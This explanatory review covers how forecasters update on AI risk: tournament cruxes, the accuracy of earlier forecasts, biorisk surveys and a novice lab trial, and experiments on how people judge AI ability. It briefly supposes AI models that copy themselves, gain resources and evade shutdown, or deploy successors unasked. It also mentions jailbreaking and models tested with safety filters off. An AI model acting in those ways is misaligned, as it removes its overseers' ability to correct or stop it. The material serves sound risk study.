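But they disagreed about whether such growth would make an existential catastrophe more likely. Ten of the 22 participants thought it would, eight thought it would make one less likely, and four thought it would make no difference. Some regarded runaway growth as a sign that people had managed to control very powerful AI. Others thought that AI useful enough to cause such growth would also be dangerous. A poll of growth forecasts alone would not show this disagreement.

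### How the researchers scored a crux

Participants and researchers came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes, and the researchers turned the most promising into forecasting questions, nearly all about events by 2030. For each question, participants estimated the probability of the event and the probability of existential catastrophe if it happened. The researchers then used the law of total probability to calculate the risk if the event did not happen. Participants spent about ten minutes on most forecasts, but about an hour on each of four questions.

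Rosenberg and colleagues gave each crux two scores. Its *value of information* is how much learning the answer would change one person's estimate, on average. Its *value of discrimination* is how much closer learning the answer would bring two people's estimates, on average. Both scores weight each possible answer by its probability, so a question about an alarming event can score low if the event is unlikely. The sceptics' median risk estimate would rise from 0.1% to 1.3% if AI killed large and growing numbers of people in two separate incidents by 2030, but they gave those incidents a probability of 0.25%, so the question had a low value of information for them.

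The researchers' main example involves a sceptic they call Blake and a worried participant they call Yael. The question was whether, by the end of 2030, METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude that leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown.

| | Chance of a "yes" | Risk before | Risk after "yes" | Risk after "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
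| Blake | 15% | 0.20% | 0.22% | 0.196% |
| Yael | 31.5% | 22.9% | 30.5% | 19.4% |

Blake and Yael begin 22.7 percentage points apart. A "yes" would leave them about 30.3 points apart, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake hardly would. A "no" would leave them 19.2 points apart. To combine their two probabilities of a "yes", the researchers convert each to odds and take the geometric mean, which gives 22%. The expected gap is then

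0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2 ≈ 21.7 points

This gap is about one percentage point smaller than at the start, a reduction of roughly 4.5%. Rosenberg and colleagues report a 5.35% reduction because they measure disagreement on a logarithmic scale, where a change from 0.1% to 0.2% counts for more than a change from 15% to 18%.

Yael has no reason to expect her estimate to fall, so this result does not predict that she and Blake will meet somewhere in the middle. If the formula uses her 31.5% probability that the tests will find these abilities, the expected gap stays at 22.7 points, because the average of her two possible future estimates has to equal her present one. With Blake's 15%, the expected gap drops to 20.9 points. The expected convergence therefore comes from their disagreement about what the tests will find. If 2030 passes without such a finding, Yael will have been more surprised than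 Blake and will have changed her estimate more.

### Strong and weak cruxes

The METR question was the best of those tested for bringing the sides together. The researchers compared every sceptic with every worried participant, and the question was the strongest crux for 49 of the 121 pairs, counting both its ten-minute and one-hour versions. The next best question was the strongest for seven pairs. The METR question would be expected to remove 23% of the disagreement for one pair, though it would widen the gap for a few others.

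The table gives median answers for a selection of the cruxes, with the sceptics' figure first in each cell.

| Event (by 2030 unless stated) | Chance | Risk if it happens | Risk if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests find that AI can copy itself, gain resources and evade shutdown | 1% / 25% | 1.00% / 25% | 0.10% / 22.8% |
| AI writes and deploys better AI-writing software unasked | 2% / 10% | 0.21% / 30% | 0.10% / 20.7% |
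| A robotic AI assembles a complex model car from instructions | 5% / 20% | 0.20% / 25% | 0.12% / 20% |
| AI solves novel mathematical problems | 20% / 10% | 0.12% / 20% | 0.10% / 23.8% |
| US growth averages at least 4% a year from 2023 | 10% / 25% | 0.10% / 25% | 0.10% / 25% |
| World economy grows by more than 15% in a year (by 2070) | 2% / 43% | 0.50% / 26% | 0.10% / 19.8% |
| Three of five named safety researchers halve their risk estimates | 3% / 20% | 0.10% / 6% | 0.10% / 32.4% |

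The two sides' estimates of conditional risk (third column) are far apart in every row. Even if AI were writing and releasing its own improved successors, the median sceptic would put the risk at about 0.2%.

The median participant on either side would not change their estimate of the risk because of short-term economic growth. More than half of each group saw no clear connection between the two, and many pointed out that 4% growth would not be unusual by historical standards. Neither group's median estimate would change if AI wrote five published academic reviews and five of Apple's most popular apps. The sceptics would barely change their estimate if AI solved new mathematical problems, which they thought more likely than the worried group did. News coverage of AI often reports such milestones, but few people in this debate treated them as evidence about catastrophe.

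The dangerous-abilities tests were different because they addressed a specific doubt among sceptics, many of whom thought the case for AI seeking power was theoretical and undemonstrated. A successful demonstration would raise the sceptics' median risk estimate tenfold. Some in the worried group would become more afraid because the dangerous abilities had arrived early, but others would be slightly reassured that testers had caught them.

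For each group, the most informative question about events before 2030 was whether people who reasoned like them would change their minds. Sceptics would respond most if superforecasters became more worried, while worried participants would respond most if leading safety researchers became less worried. The median sceptic would ignore a change among the safety researchers, so learning the answer to that question would be expected to widen the typical gap between the groups by about 10%. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants would be more likely to take a change of mind by people they trust as a sign that important evidence had appeared than to simply copy their peers.

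All these conditional forecasts are fragile. When worried participants spent ten minutes on the question about escalating deaths caused by AI, their median risk given a "yes" was 37%. When they spent an hour on nearly the same question, it was 17%, below their starting estimate. With 11 people on each side, most of the list's order could also be due to chance. And participants mostly treated each event as a clue about what else had happened by 2030, so their answers do not measure the effect of the event itself. For example, a new safety law might make someone more worried because they think only a frightening development could have led a government to pass it.

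There is also some evidence that people predict their own updates badly. Worried participants often expected new AI policies to make little difference to their estimates, but during the same eight weeks a few of them lowered their estimates substantially because of policymakers' response to AI.

Rosenberg and colleagues attribute much of the remaining disagreement to how the two groups reason. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps, while the worried group gave such arguments more weight. One reader of the online summary asked whether the worried group trusts long arguments on all subjects or only on AI risk, which would look like special pleading. Another replied that anyone who predicts a break with historical trends has to rely on theory. The first reader accepted this but thought an argument that fails to persuade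 people with good forecasting records is probably not good enough.

### Checking the 2022 forecasts

That last objection holds only if a good record on short-run questions makes someone a better judge of AI risk. The tournament has begun to test this. By mid-2025, the answers to 38 of its 172 questions were known, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared them with the forecasts.

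Both groups had underestimated AI. Three of the questions were about scores on standard language model tests: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many academic subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). The table shows the probability each group had given to the actual results, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

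| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score reached | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score reached | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score reached | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts did better, but even they had considered each of these outcomes less likely than not. The average superforecaster probability corresponds to odds of about 9 to 1 against, and the average expert probability to about 3 to 1 against. The four results are not independent evidence, however, because the same few years of progress in language models produced all of them. Anyone who underestimated that progress was likely to be wrong about all four.

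The experts anticipated AI progress better than the superforecasters did, but the climate questions are a reason for caution about trusting them on AI's dangers too. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts also made the larger overestimate of how much carbon dioxide machines would be capturing from the air. Perhaps the experts expected more of new technology in general, which would have made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate.

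Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. Participants' short-run accuracy did not predict their estimates of the various long-term risks. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

Forecasting skill may still be relevant to judging AI risk. The participants differed little in accuracy, which makes any correlation hard to find. The questions also rewarded caution about predicting change, which may not help in judging existential risk. Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend, partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen. A rule that predicts no change will score well until something unprecedented happens, such as an existential catastrophe.

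The accuracy check used risk estimates from 2022, so it cannot show whether people who underestimated AI later became more afraid of it. The sceptics in the 2023 debate might have had little reason to, because they already gave powerful AI a 90% chance of arriving by 2100. If its early arrival raised that probability to 100% and their conditional risk stayed at 0.13%, their total risk estimate would rise by only about 0.01 percentage points. A larger increase would require a higher conditional risk, for example if faster progress convinced them that society would have too little time to respond.

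Researchers can separate these possibilities only by questioning the same people repeatedly. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute announced a panel that would collect experts' predictions of AI progress over time. To test how those predictions relate to concern, such a panel would need to ask in every round for both timelines and estimates of conditional risk.

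## How biology test results changed forecasts of an outbreak

Researchers have come closest to such a test in studying the risk of engineered disease. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a 2025 study in which 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. They then estimated it again for 13 scenarios in which AI had reached a particular capability.

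The median expert first put the chance of an outbreak at 0.3%, and then at 1.5% assuming AI had matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. Some of the other assumed capabilities raised the estimate about as much, and the superforecasters gave similar answers.

The test has about 300 questions about experiments that have gone wrong and how to fix them. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, wrote it to measure practical knowledge that is hard to find in textbooks. Three dozen leading experts averaged only 22% on the portions they took, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*.

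The two estimates also imply that the experts thought AI was unlikely to do this soon. The scenario had AI matching the virologists in early 2026. If a person's overall risk is 0.3% and their risk given that result is 1.5%, they can give the result a probability of at most 20%, and only if they think there is no risk without it. If they put the risk without it at 0.2%, the probability is about 8%. (Combining medians from two questions gives only rough figures.)

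Safeguards greatly lowered the estimates. In another scenario, in which AI had enabled half of all non-experts to make an influenza virus, the median expert put the risk at 1.25%. That estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safety rules) and the law required suppliers of synthetic genetic material to screen customers and orders. These measures removed about nine-tenths of the increase. Someone who expects governments and companies to adopt them can therefore believe that AI will become very capable in biology without raising their estimate of the risk much.

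### How soon AI passed the virology test

Most of the experts expected AI to reach the listed capabilities between 2030 and 2040. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the paper on the study, reports that the median respondent expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030. In April 2025, within months of the survey, the institute and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model had already matched them. METR (2026) reports that o3 did better than 94% of virologists on questions in their own specialities.

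If the conditional forecasts accurately predicted how people would react, forecasters who knew about o3's score should have raised their estimates to about 1.5%. A later survey suggests they did not. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues questioned 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists, no earlier than August 2025. The respondents' median estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 was 0.3%, the same as the first panel's estimate before o3.

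The comparison is loose because the panels and the definitions of the event differed. The later survey also counted an outbreak that caused $1 trillion in damage, whatever the number of deaths. This broader definition should have raised the estimate, so it does not explain why the figure stayed at 0.3%.

Some of the 77 forecasters may not have known about o3's score, or may have doubted that a written test shows much about what people can do in a laboratory. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google strengthened their precautions in 2025, when they could no longer rule out that their models could help people with little scientific background develop biological weapons.

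The original question asked people to imagine AI passing the test several years before they expected it to. They may have raised their estimates partly because they assumed that AI in such a world would be advancing extraordinarily fast in every field. When o3 passed the test, they could see that most of the other changes they had imagined had not happened.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

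A model's score on a written test does not show whether a beginner could use its advice. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of *uplift*, which is how much access to AI improves people's success at a task. The trial recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Half, chosen at random, could use only the internet, while the rest could also use the best models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with the safety filters switched off.

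Over eight weeks, the participants spent up to 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks. They were given a list of goals and hardly any instructions. Three core tasks used low-risk materials to represent the main skills needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence. Scientists judged whether each sample met the standard without knowing which group it came from.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Hong and colleagues calculate that they had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by the non-profit that ran the trial, puts the likely success rate with AI between 0.69 and 2.4 times the rate without it. The trial is good evidence against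 a very large effect in mid-2025 but weak evidence against a moderate one.

Some results suggested that AI helped. The AI group had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks and generally got further through each task even when they did not finish it. The clearest difference was on the easiest of the core tasks, which 69% of the AI group completed, compared with 55% of the other group. The AI group also completed it about six days sooner, a difference that would rarely occur by chance alone.

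Between the second and eighth weeks of the trial, people in the AI group came to think the models were helping them less, while people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model.

### Forecasts before and after the trial

Before the results were known, Parry and colleagues asked their 77 forecasters to predict how many participants would complete the core tasks. The table gives the median predictions. The last column divides the success rate with AI by the rate without it.

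| | Internet only | Internet and AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The virologists' predictions were the furthest from the result, mostly because they overestimated what beginners could do without AI. People who have done such work for years may have forgotten how hard it is to learn. The virologists also expected AI to help less, in relative terms, than the superforecasters did. But the groups were small, and the differences between them were not statistically significant.

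Superforecasters did better than specialists here, but the Forecasting Research Institute found that in the 2022 tournament they had underestimated AI's test scores by more than specialists had. If superforecasters generally expect little change, that would explain both results, so neither result shows which group is better at judging AI.

The trial showed that forecasters had greatly overestimated how many people would succeed, with or without AI. It did not refute their view of how much AI helps in relative terms, because the median forecaster expected AI to multiply the success rate by about 2.3, which is just inside the range that Active Site considers likely.

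Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again, this time knowing the biology test results. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of an outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The forecasters lowered their estimates of novices' ability to build a virus by considerably more.

Surprise at the trial's results does not seem to explain who changed their minds. Of the 15 people who had predicted the results best, six (40%) lowered their estimates, the same share as among all 65. But even these 15 may have overestimated AI's effect somewhat, and the group is so small that the comparison is only suggestive.

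The trial may not be the only reason the median fell. By the second survey, respondents had also seen one another's forecasts, and no comparison group saw the forecasts without the results. The estimates also moved closer together between the two surveys, and either kind of information could have caused this. In the first survey, the middle half of the estimates ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range that was much larger than the change in the median after the trial.

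### Why risk moves less than capability

Parry and colleagues also asked what the forecasters would think if a repeat of the trial with newer models found a much larger effect. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) used a mathematical model to answer a similar question about attacks by individuals or very small groups. In his main scenario, AI enables another 10% of people with a science or engineering degree to make a virus as complex as influenza and helps them plan an attack. He estimates that about 11 times as many people could then engineer a virus.

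| Assumed change in capability | Change in annual risk | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Success with AI rises from 5% to 25% (5 times) | 0.3% to 0.7% (2.3 times) | Parry and colleagues |
| Success rises from 5% to 50% (10 times) | 0.3% to 1.3% (4.3 times) | Parry and colleagues |
| People able to engineer a virus rise from 89,000 to 981,000 (11 times) | 0.15% to 1.05% (7 times) | Righetti |

In every row, risk rises by a smaller factor than capability. Either the newly capable people must be less dangerous on average, or part of the risk must be independent of how many people are capable. The other things an attacker needs, such as a motive, materials and a pathogen that spreads, keep the risk low but do not by themselves make it rise more slowly. For example, if one capable person in ten million tries to cause an epidemic each year and one attempt in five works, ten times as many capable people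 would mean ten times the risk.

Righetti's estimates include the first of these effects. He thinks that, among people able to make a virus, those with doctorates in laboratory biology are the most likely to try, at about 0.3 in a million each year, compared with 0.03 in a million for those with only a first degree in science or engineering. AI mostly adds people without doctorates to the capable group. Righetti assumes that AI would also double the rate at which these people try, but their rate would still be far below that of people with doctorates. His totals imply that the share of all capable people who try each year would fall by about a third, from about 0.08 to 0.05 in a million, so an 11-fold increase in capable people would lead to a sevenfold increase in risk.

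The second effect may explain the forecasters' answers. Their question covered laboratory accidents as well as deliberate attacks, and a trained scientist can cause either without help from a chatbot. If such causes account for 0.2 percentage points of the 0.3%, and novices with AI account for the other 0.1, then making novices five times as successful raises the total to 0.2 + 0.5, or 0.7%, which is the forecasters' median. Making them ten times as successful raises it to 1.2%, close to the median of 1.3%. The forecasters may not have reasoned this way, and the close match could be a coincidence, but the example shows how a sensible person could only roughly double their estimate in response to a fivefold uplift.

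Forecasters also had reasons to think success in the trial would overstate what a novice could do alone. Participants worked in a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to buy materials or set anything up. They practised the skills as separate tasks, and the virus they worked with was simpler to make than influenza. An attacker would also face the police and, in some places, companies that screen orders. If a trial found large uplift, governments might tighten these defences before many people could exploit that uplift.

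These reasons apply to biological attacks by people with few resources. A capability that removed a different obstacle could change the risk more. When Righetti's model also includes AI that can help identify pathogens capable of causing an epidemic, his estimate of expected deaths rises from 14,000 to 50,000 a year. His ranges are very wide. After the first change, his central estimate of the annual chance of an epidemic is 1%, but the 90% range runs from 0.15% to about 13%. Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model and gave somewhat lower figures, with the chance rising from 0.1% to 0.6%.

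The estimates in the two surveys and Righetti's report are not comparable enough to show a trend. The first survey's 1.5% for an AI breakthrough came from biology and biosecurity experts who were asked to imagine a result on a written test. The second survey's 0.7% came from a mixed group that included superforecasters and was asked about a laboratory trial, so the lower figure does not show that concern fell. Righetti's figures cover only deliberate attacks by individuals or very small groups, leaving out accidents and state programmes. The sources are also not fully independent, because Righetti co-authored the trial and the Forecasting Research Institute helped run a survey for his report.

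### Written tests and hands-on trials as evidence

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested novices on written and computer-based biology problems instead of laboratory work. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. The models included o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, which were also available in the laboratory trial. Models from the same period thus greatly improved novices' accuracy on these problems but did not detectably increase the share of novices who completed all the core laboratory tasks.

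One explanation is that laboratory work depends on skills that people learn by watching and practising. Another is that novices cannot tell good advice from bad. Joe Torres, a co-author of the trial, told Hindustan Times that the models often gave answers that "looked plausible but were wrong". An expert might notice the mistake or ask a better question.

Novices had trouble using AI even on written problems. According to Hindustan Times, they scored 28% on the Virology Capabilities Test with help from AI, while the latest models scored between 55% and 61% on their own.

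This could mean that written tests exaggerate the danger, or that the trial understated what more experienced users could achieve. Participants had only four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, though a photograph might have helped a model diagnose a problem. But people who used the models more were not noticeably more successful. Hong and colleagues think both explanations may be partly right and warn against treating their result as a worst case.

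A written test is better at ruling a danger out than at establishing it. While AI scored well below experts, companies could cite the scores as a reason to think that it would not help an attacker much. A high score removes that reason, but it does not show that a novice could carry out an attack with AI's help. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) makes the same distinction and describes the virology test as a measure of relevant knowledge, not of the ability to misuse biology from start to finish.

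Trials are more direct evidence of what a novice could do, but they are slow. Another co-author of the trial wrote in METR's article that preparing and running it took four people more than a year and cost $1.9 million. Companies released four leading models during the eight weeks of laboratory work alone. As of early October 2026, nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models. The result therefore applies to models more than a year old, and companies have since released models that do better on written tests.

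It also describes only beginners. Trained biologists need less help and can better judge the help AI gives, so AI could matter more to them even if it does little for novices. The METR article argues that trials with teams of experts are essential but will be harder to run, because experts are hard to recruit and success at original research is hard to define.

The author would like laboratory trials about twice a year. Parry and colleagues' forecasters have already predicted the success rate with AI in a repeat trial, with a median of 7% for 2026 models and 11% for 2030 models. If the rate turned out to be 25%, researchers could check whether the same people raised their estimates of an outbreak to about 0.7%, as they said they would, or left them close to 0.3%, as the second panel's answers suggest many forecasters did after o3 passed the virology test.

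## Experiments on how people judge what AI can do

People who see a chatbot solve a hard equation or get a simple sum wrong have to guess what else it can do. Biosecurity researchers face a similar problem when they decide how well a score on a written test predicts success in a laboratory.

People have a lot of practice guessing what someone can do from how they handle other tasks. For example, a colleague who can't add two fractions probably can't do calculus either. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) argue in *Human Learning about AI* that people reason about AI in the same way. They call this *human projection*, the assumption that what is hard or easy for people is hard or easy for AI.

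### What a single answer reveals

In Dreyfuss and Raux's model, people assume that a person or an AI has a single level of ability in a field and that each task has a single level of difficulty. Greater ability raises the chance of success, and greater difficulty lowers it. Failing an easy task is stronger evidence of low ability than failing a hard one, and solving a hard task is stronger evidence of high ability than solving an easy one. The statistical models that examiners use to score school tests work the same way.

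The model then adds projection:

perceived difficulty for AI = λ × difficulty for people + (1 − λ) × actual difficulty for AI

People with a λ of 0 judge correctly which tasks are hard for AI, while those with a λ of 1 go entirely by what is hard for people. If 90% of people get a problem wrong but an AI gets it wrong only 20% of the time, someone with a λ of 0.5 would rate the problem's difficulty for AI at 55, halfway between the two.

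This example uses invented numbers to show how projection can mislead. A person and an AI each have a 50% chance of being strong at mathematics and a 50% chance of being weak. Both get an easy problem wrong.

| | Person | AI with uneven skills |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of failing an easy problem, if strong | 2% | 20% |
| Chance of failing an easy problem, if weak | 30% | 40% |
| Chance of solving a hard problem, if strong | 80% | 80% |
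| Chance of solving a hard problem, if weak | 10% | 60% |
| Chance of being strong, after the failure | 6% | 33% |
| Expected success on a hard problem, before the failure | 45% | 70% |
| Expected success on a hard problem, after the failure | 14% | 67% |

A weak person is 15 times as likely as a strong one to fail the easy problem, so the odds become 15 to 1 that the person is weak. A weak AI is only twice as likely to fail as a strong one, so the odds become 2 to 1. The failure is therefore a good reason to expect much less of the person on hard problems, but hardly any reason to expect less of the AI. An observer who judged the AI by the person's column would wrongly dismiss it.

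The same mistake can lead people to overestimate an AI. If the person and the AI had each solved a hard problem instead, the chance of being strong would rise to 89% for the person but only to 57% for the AI.

### Predicting ChatGPT's mathematics

To test the model, Dreyfuss and Raux needed tasks whose difficulty for people was unrelated to their difficulty for an AI. They gave adults online 414 multiple-choice questions from an international school mathematics test, and counted a question as harder the more people got it wrong. In August 2023 they gave the same questions to ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. It got 82% right and failed about as often on the questions people found easy as on those they found hard.

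In December 2023, researchers asked 911 people to predict how likely ChatGPT was to have answered particular questions correctly. Another 222 people made the same predictions about a randomly chosen person. Participants tried each question themselves first and could earn a small bonus for accurate predictions.

The average prediction for ChatGPT was 80%, very close to its real score. Participants expected it to get about 90% of the easiest questions right and 65% of the hardest, but they had almost no idea which questions it would get wrong. Their predictions explained only 0.2% of the variation in its answers.

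Predictions about people fell with difficulty about twice as steeply as predictions about ChatGPT, from 85% to 30%. Participants may have only half projected human difficulty onto ChatGPT, but Dreyfuss and Raux attribute part of the difference to a belief that machines are better at mathematics in general. Among the tenth of participants who were most optimistic about people (only about 22 participants), predictions about people fell with difficulty at nearly the same rate as predictions about ChatGPT.

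Participants then predicted whether ChatGPT had solved one more hard question, saw its answer to a different question, and predicted again. Dreyfuss and Raux varied whether that answer was right or wrong and whether the question it answered was easy or hard for people. Their estimates imply that a success on a hard question raised expectations by about 13 percentage points more than a success on an easy one. A failure on an easy question lowered them by about 5 points more than a failure on a hard one. Neither difference was justified, since how hard a question was for people did not predict ChatGPT's performance.

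The smaller effect of failures may be due partly to the design. Participants were always predicting performance on a hard question, so a mistake on an easy one may have seemed less relevant. Predictions about easy questions might have fallen further.

Dreyfuss and Raux do not claim that projection is irrational. Someone who knows little about AI has to start from some assumption, and judging each task separately would take much longer. Whether projection misleads people also depends on the AI. Dreyfuss and Raux gave the same questions to Google's Bard, whose success rate fell by about 0.3 points for each extra point of human difficulty. Participants had expected almost exactly the same rate of decline from ChatGPT, so their assumption would have been roughly right for Bard. GPT-4 solved nearly all the easiest questions and did only slightly worse as they got harder, so there was less scope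 to seriously overestimate or underestimate it.

### Presenting AI as less human

If people project because they think of AI as a kind of person, they should project less when an AI seems less human. In August 2024, Dreyfuss and Raux presented the same AI to some participants as "Morgan", with a human-like logo, and to others as a "black box". The AI solved 66% of both grade-school and high-school problems, while people solved 78% of the grade-school problems and 23% of the high-school ones. The best strategy was therefore to give the grade-school problems to people and the high-school problems to the AI.

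Participants worked through 60 problems, handing each to the AI or to a random person and seeing whether the answer was right. They then chose who would do a final set of each of the two kinds of problem. Of those who had worked with Morgan, 34% gave it both sets, compared with 15% of those who had worked with the black box. Only 117 people took part, but the share was also lower with the black box in an earlier sample of 309. In that sample, people who worked with the black box were no more likely to choose the best strategy, apparently because some misjudged which problems were harder for people.

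In the larger sample, people who expected more of Morgan on easy problems still expected more of it on hard ones after all 60 problems. Among people who had worked with the black box, the two expectations were no longer detectably related.

Dreyfuss and Raux's model predicts that someone who judges how hard a task is for AI entirely by how hard it is for people never settles on using AI for only one of two kinds of task. After good results on one kind, they conclude that AI is better than people at both, and after bad results, they conclude that it is worse at both. Someone who never uses AI sees no results, so they can stay pessimistic indefinitely. As AI improves, people who judge it this way adopt it later than they should and then use it for too many tasks.

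### Strange mistakes in parenting advice

Dreyfuss and Raux also studied Dewey, a chatbot that answers questions on ParentData.org. Dewey matches each question to an answer in a library that staff have checked, so when it fails, it usually gives a sound answer to a different question. One user asked for the best brand of car seat. Neither advice on where to install a car seat nor a discussion of baby food brands would answer that question, but a person who talked about baby food would seem much more confused than one who talked about installation.

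The researchers collected pairs of real answers that other parents had rated as equally useless but not equally reasonable. They then showed 905 parents and expectant parents three useful answers from Dewey, followed by two useless ones. Half saw the more reasonable useless answers, and half saw the less reasonable ones. The less reasonable answers reduced expectations of Dewey's performance by 80% more than the more reasonable ones did, and reduced trust in it by 75% more.

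They also affected what people did. At the end, participants could take a link to Dewey or to a collection of parenting articles. The share who chose Dewey was about 9 percentage points lower in the group that saw the stranger mistakes. Among those who chose it, 2.3% in that group used it within three weeks, compared with 6.5% in the other group. Few people in either group used it, so the size of this difference is uncertain.

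Dreyfuss and Raux argue that a strange mistake reveals little about the chatbot Dewey because its software does not measure similarity as people do. Users found most of Dewey's answers very useful, which shows that a good chatbot can make baffling mistakes. But a parent who had seen only five answers could not have known that.

*The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) cites experiments from 2015 in which people became averse to a forecasting algorithm after watching it perform, even when they had seen it beat a human forecaster. The paper also suggests that people may make the opposite error by assuming that gains on standard tests will carry over to many untested tasks, but it does not test this.

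### Expecting one general intelligence

People also judge an AI's ability in one field by its performance in another. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023) tested this in January 2023 with 203 American online workers, who answered trivia questions about art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set of 12 questions, participants estimated their own score and that of either an AI or another person. Two-thirds of them then saw the real scores.

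Participants who never saw the scores expected the AI to get 3.0 more questions right per set than they did, and another person to get 0.8 more. Those who saw the scores adjusted their estimates quickly over the first four to six sets and slowly after that. After all 16 sets, they still rated an accurate AI about 0.6 questions higher than an equally accurate person.

Kelly and colleagues analysed participants' estimates with item response theory, which explains a score by the difference between someone's ability and the difficulty of the questions. A statistical model with a separate ability for each topic fitted the estimates better than one with a single general ability, so people noticed that the AI had strengths and weaknesses. But they expected its abilities to be much more closely correlated across topics than a person's, even after seeing scores in which the real correlations were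 similar for both.

This led some participants to lower estimates that were already too low. Those paired with a weak AI at first overestimated it overall but underestimated it in mathematics and video games. After the first round of scores, they lowered their estimates for all four topics.

The study does not show that this expectation is wrong for AI in general. The researchers chose language models separately for each topic so that the AI's scores would match those of real people. The "AI" that participants judged therefore had a human pattern of strengths. The abilities of a single real model might be more closely correlated than that, or less.

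One of Kelly and colleagues' results also does not fit well with human projection. Participants who had not seen any scores gave similar estimates of the AI's performance whether they thought they had done well or badly themselves, but their estimates for other people rose and fell with their own. They may have assumed that a computer can look up facts that people struggle to remember. Human projection may therefore be stronger for tasks that seem to require reasoning, such as the school mathematics questions.

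Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied a wider range of tasks. They use the term *human generalization function* for how people use what they have seen a model get right or wrong to infer where else it will succeed. They collected 19,000 examples of such inferences across 79 tasks from two large collections of language-model tests. A computer program could predict the inferences, which means that people generalise in consistent ways.

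Vafa and colleagues also found that when mistakes have serious consequences, a more capable model such as GPT-4 can do worse than a less capable one on the questions people choose to give it. Suppose people trust a weak model only with spelling, where it is wrong one time in 100. A stronger model is just as good at spelling and better at tax, and it impresses them so much that they ask it about both. It is wrong on one tax question in five, so if half of their questions are about tax, about one in ten of the answers they get is wrong.

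### Moravec's paradox and changing definitions of intelligence

Tasks that are easy for people can be hard for machines, and vice versa, a mismatch known as *Moravec's paradox*. In the 1980s the roboticist Hans Moravec pointed out that it was easier to make computers play draughts or pass intelligence tests at an adult level than to give them a one-year-old's ability to see and move. He argued that perception and movement feel effortless because our ancestors evolved them over hundreds of millions of years, while abstract reasoning feels hard because it is recent.

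Dreyfuss and Raux connect their findings to the paradox, though their mathematics data show a milder version of it, in which ChatGPT did equally well on the questions people found easy and the ones they found hard. They cite work from 2023 and 2024 to argue that the mismatch persisted in the best models of the time. In current models, it may be smaller or involve different tasks.

People sometimes respond to the mismatch by changing what they count as intelligence. Many once regarded chess as a supreme test of intellect. After IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, people commonly said that the machine had won by brute calculation. The tendency to stop seeing a task as intelligent once a machine can do it is often called the *AI effect*.

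In Dreyfuss and Raux's terms, when an AI succeeds at a hard task, the AI may be more able than people thought, or the task may be easier for machines than they thought. The second explanation was largely correct for chess, because Deep Blue could do almost nothing else. People who changed their minds about chess on those grounds learned something about machines. But someone who explains every success this way will never conclude that AI has become more capable.

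The usual evidence for the AI effect consists of historical examples like this one. They show that common opinion changed, but not whether the same people who had called chess a test of intelligence later dismissed it. A better test would be to ask people in advance what an AI would have to do to count as intelligent, then ask the same people again after an AI had done it.

Dreyfuss and Raux's participants gave ChatGPT more credit for solving a hard question than an easy one and expected more of it on the next hard question, so they did not discount its successes. But they were not asked whether it was intelligent, and they answered within minutes. The AI effect could still appear later, once people have learned how a system works or got used to it.

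### What these findings predict about concern

If people who see an AI make a simple mistake conclude that it is bad at everything, they may also think AI is less likely to become powerful soon, and so worry too little about catastrophe. An AI winning a gold medal in mathematics could have the opposite effect if people conclude from it that the AI is also good at planning, persuasion or biology.

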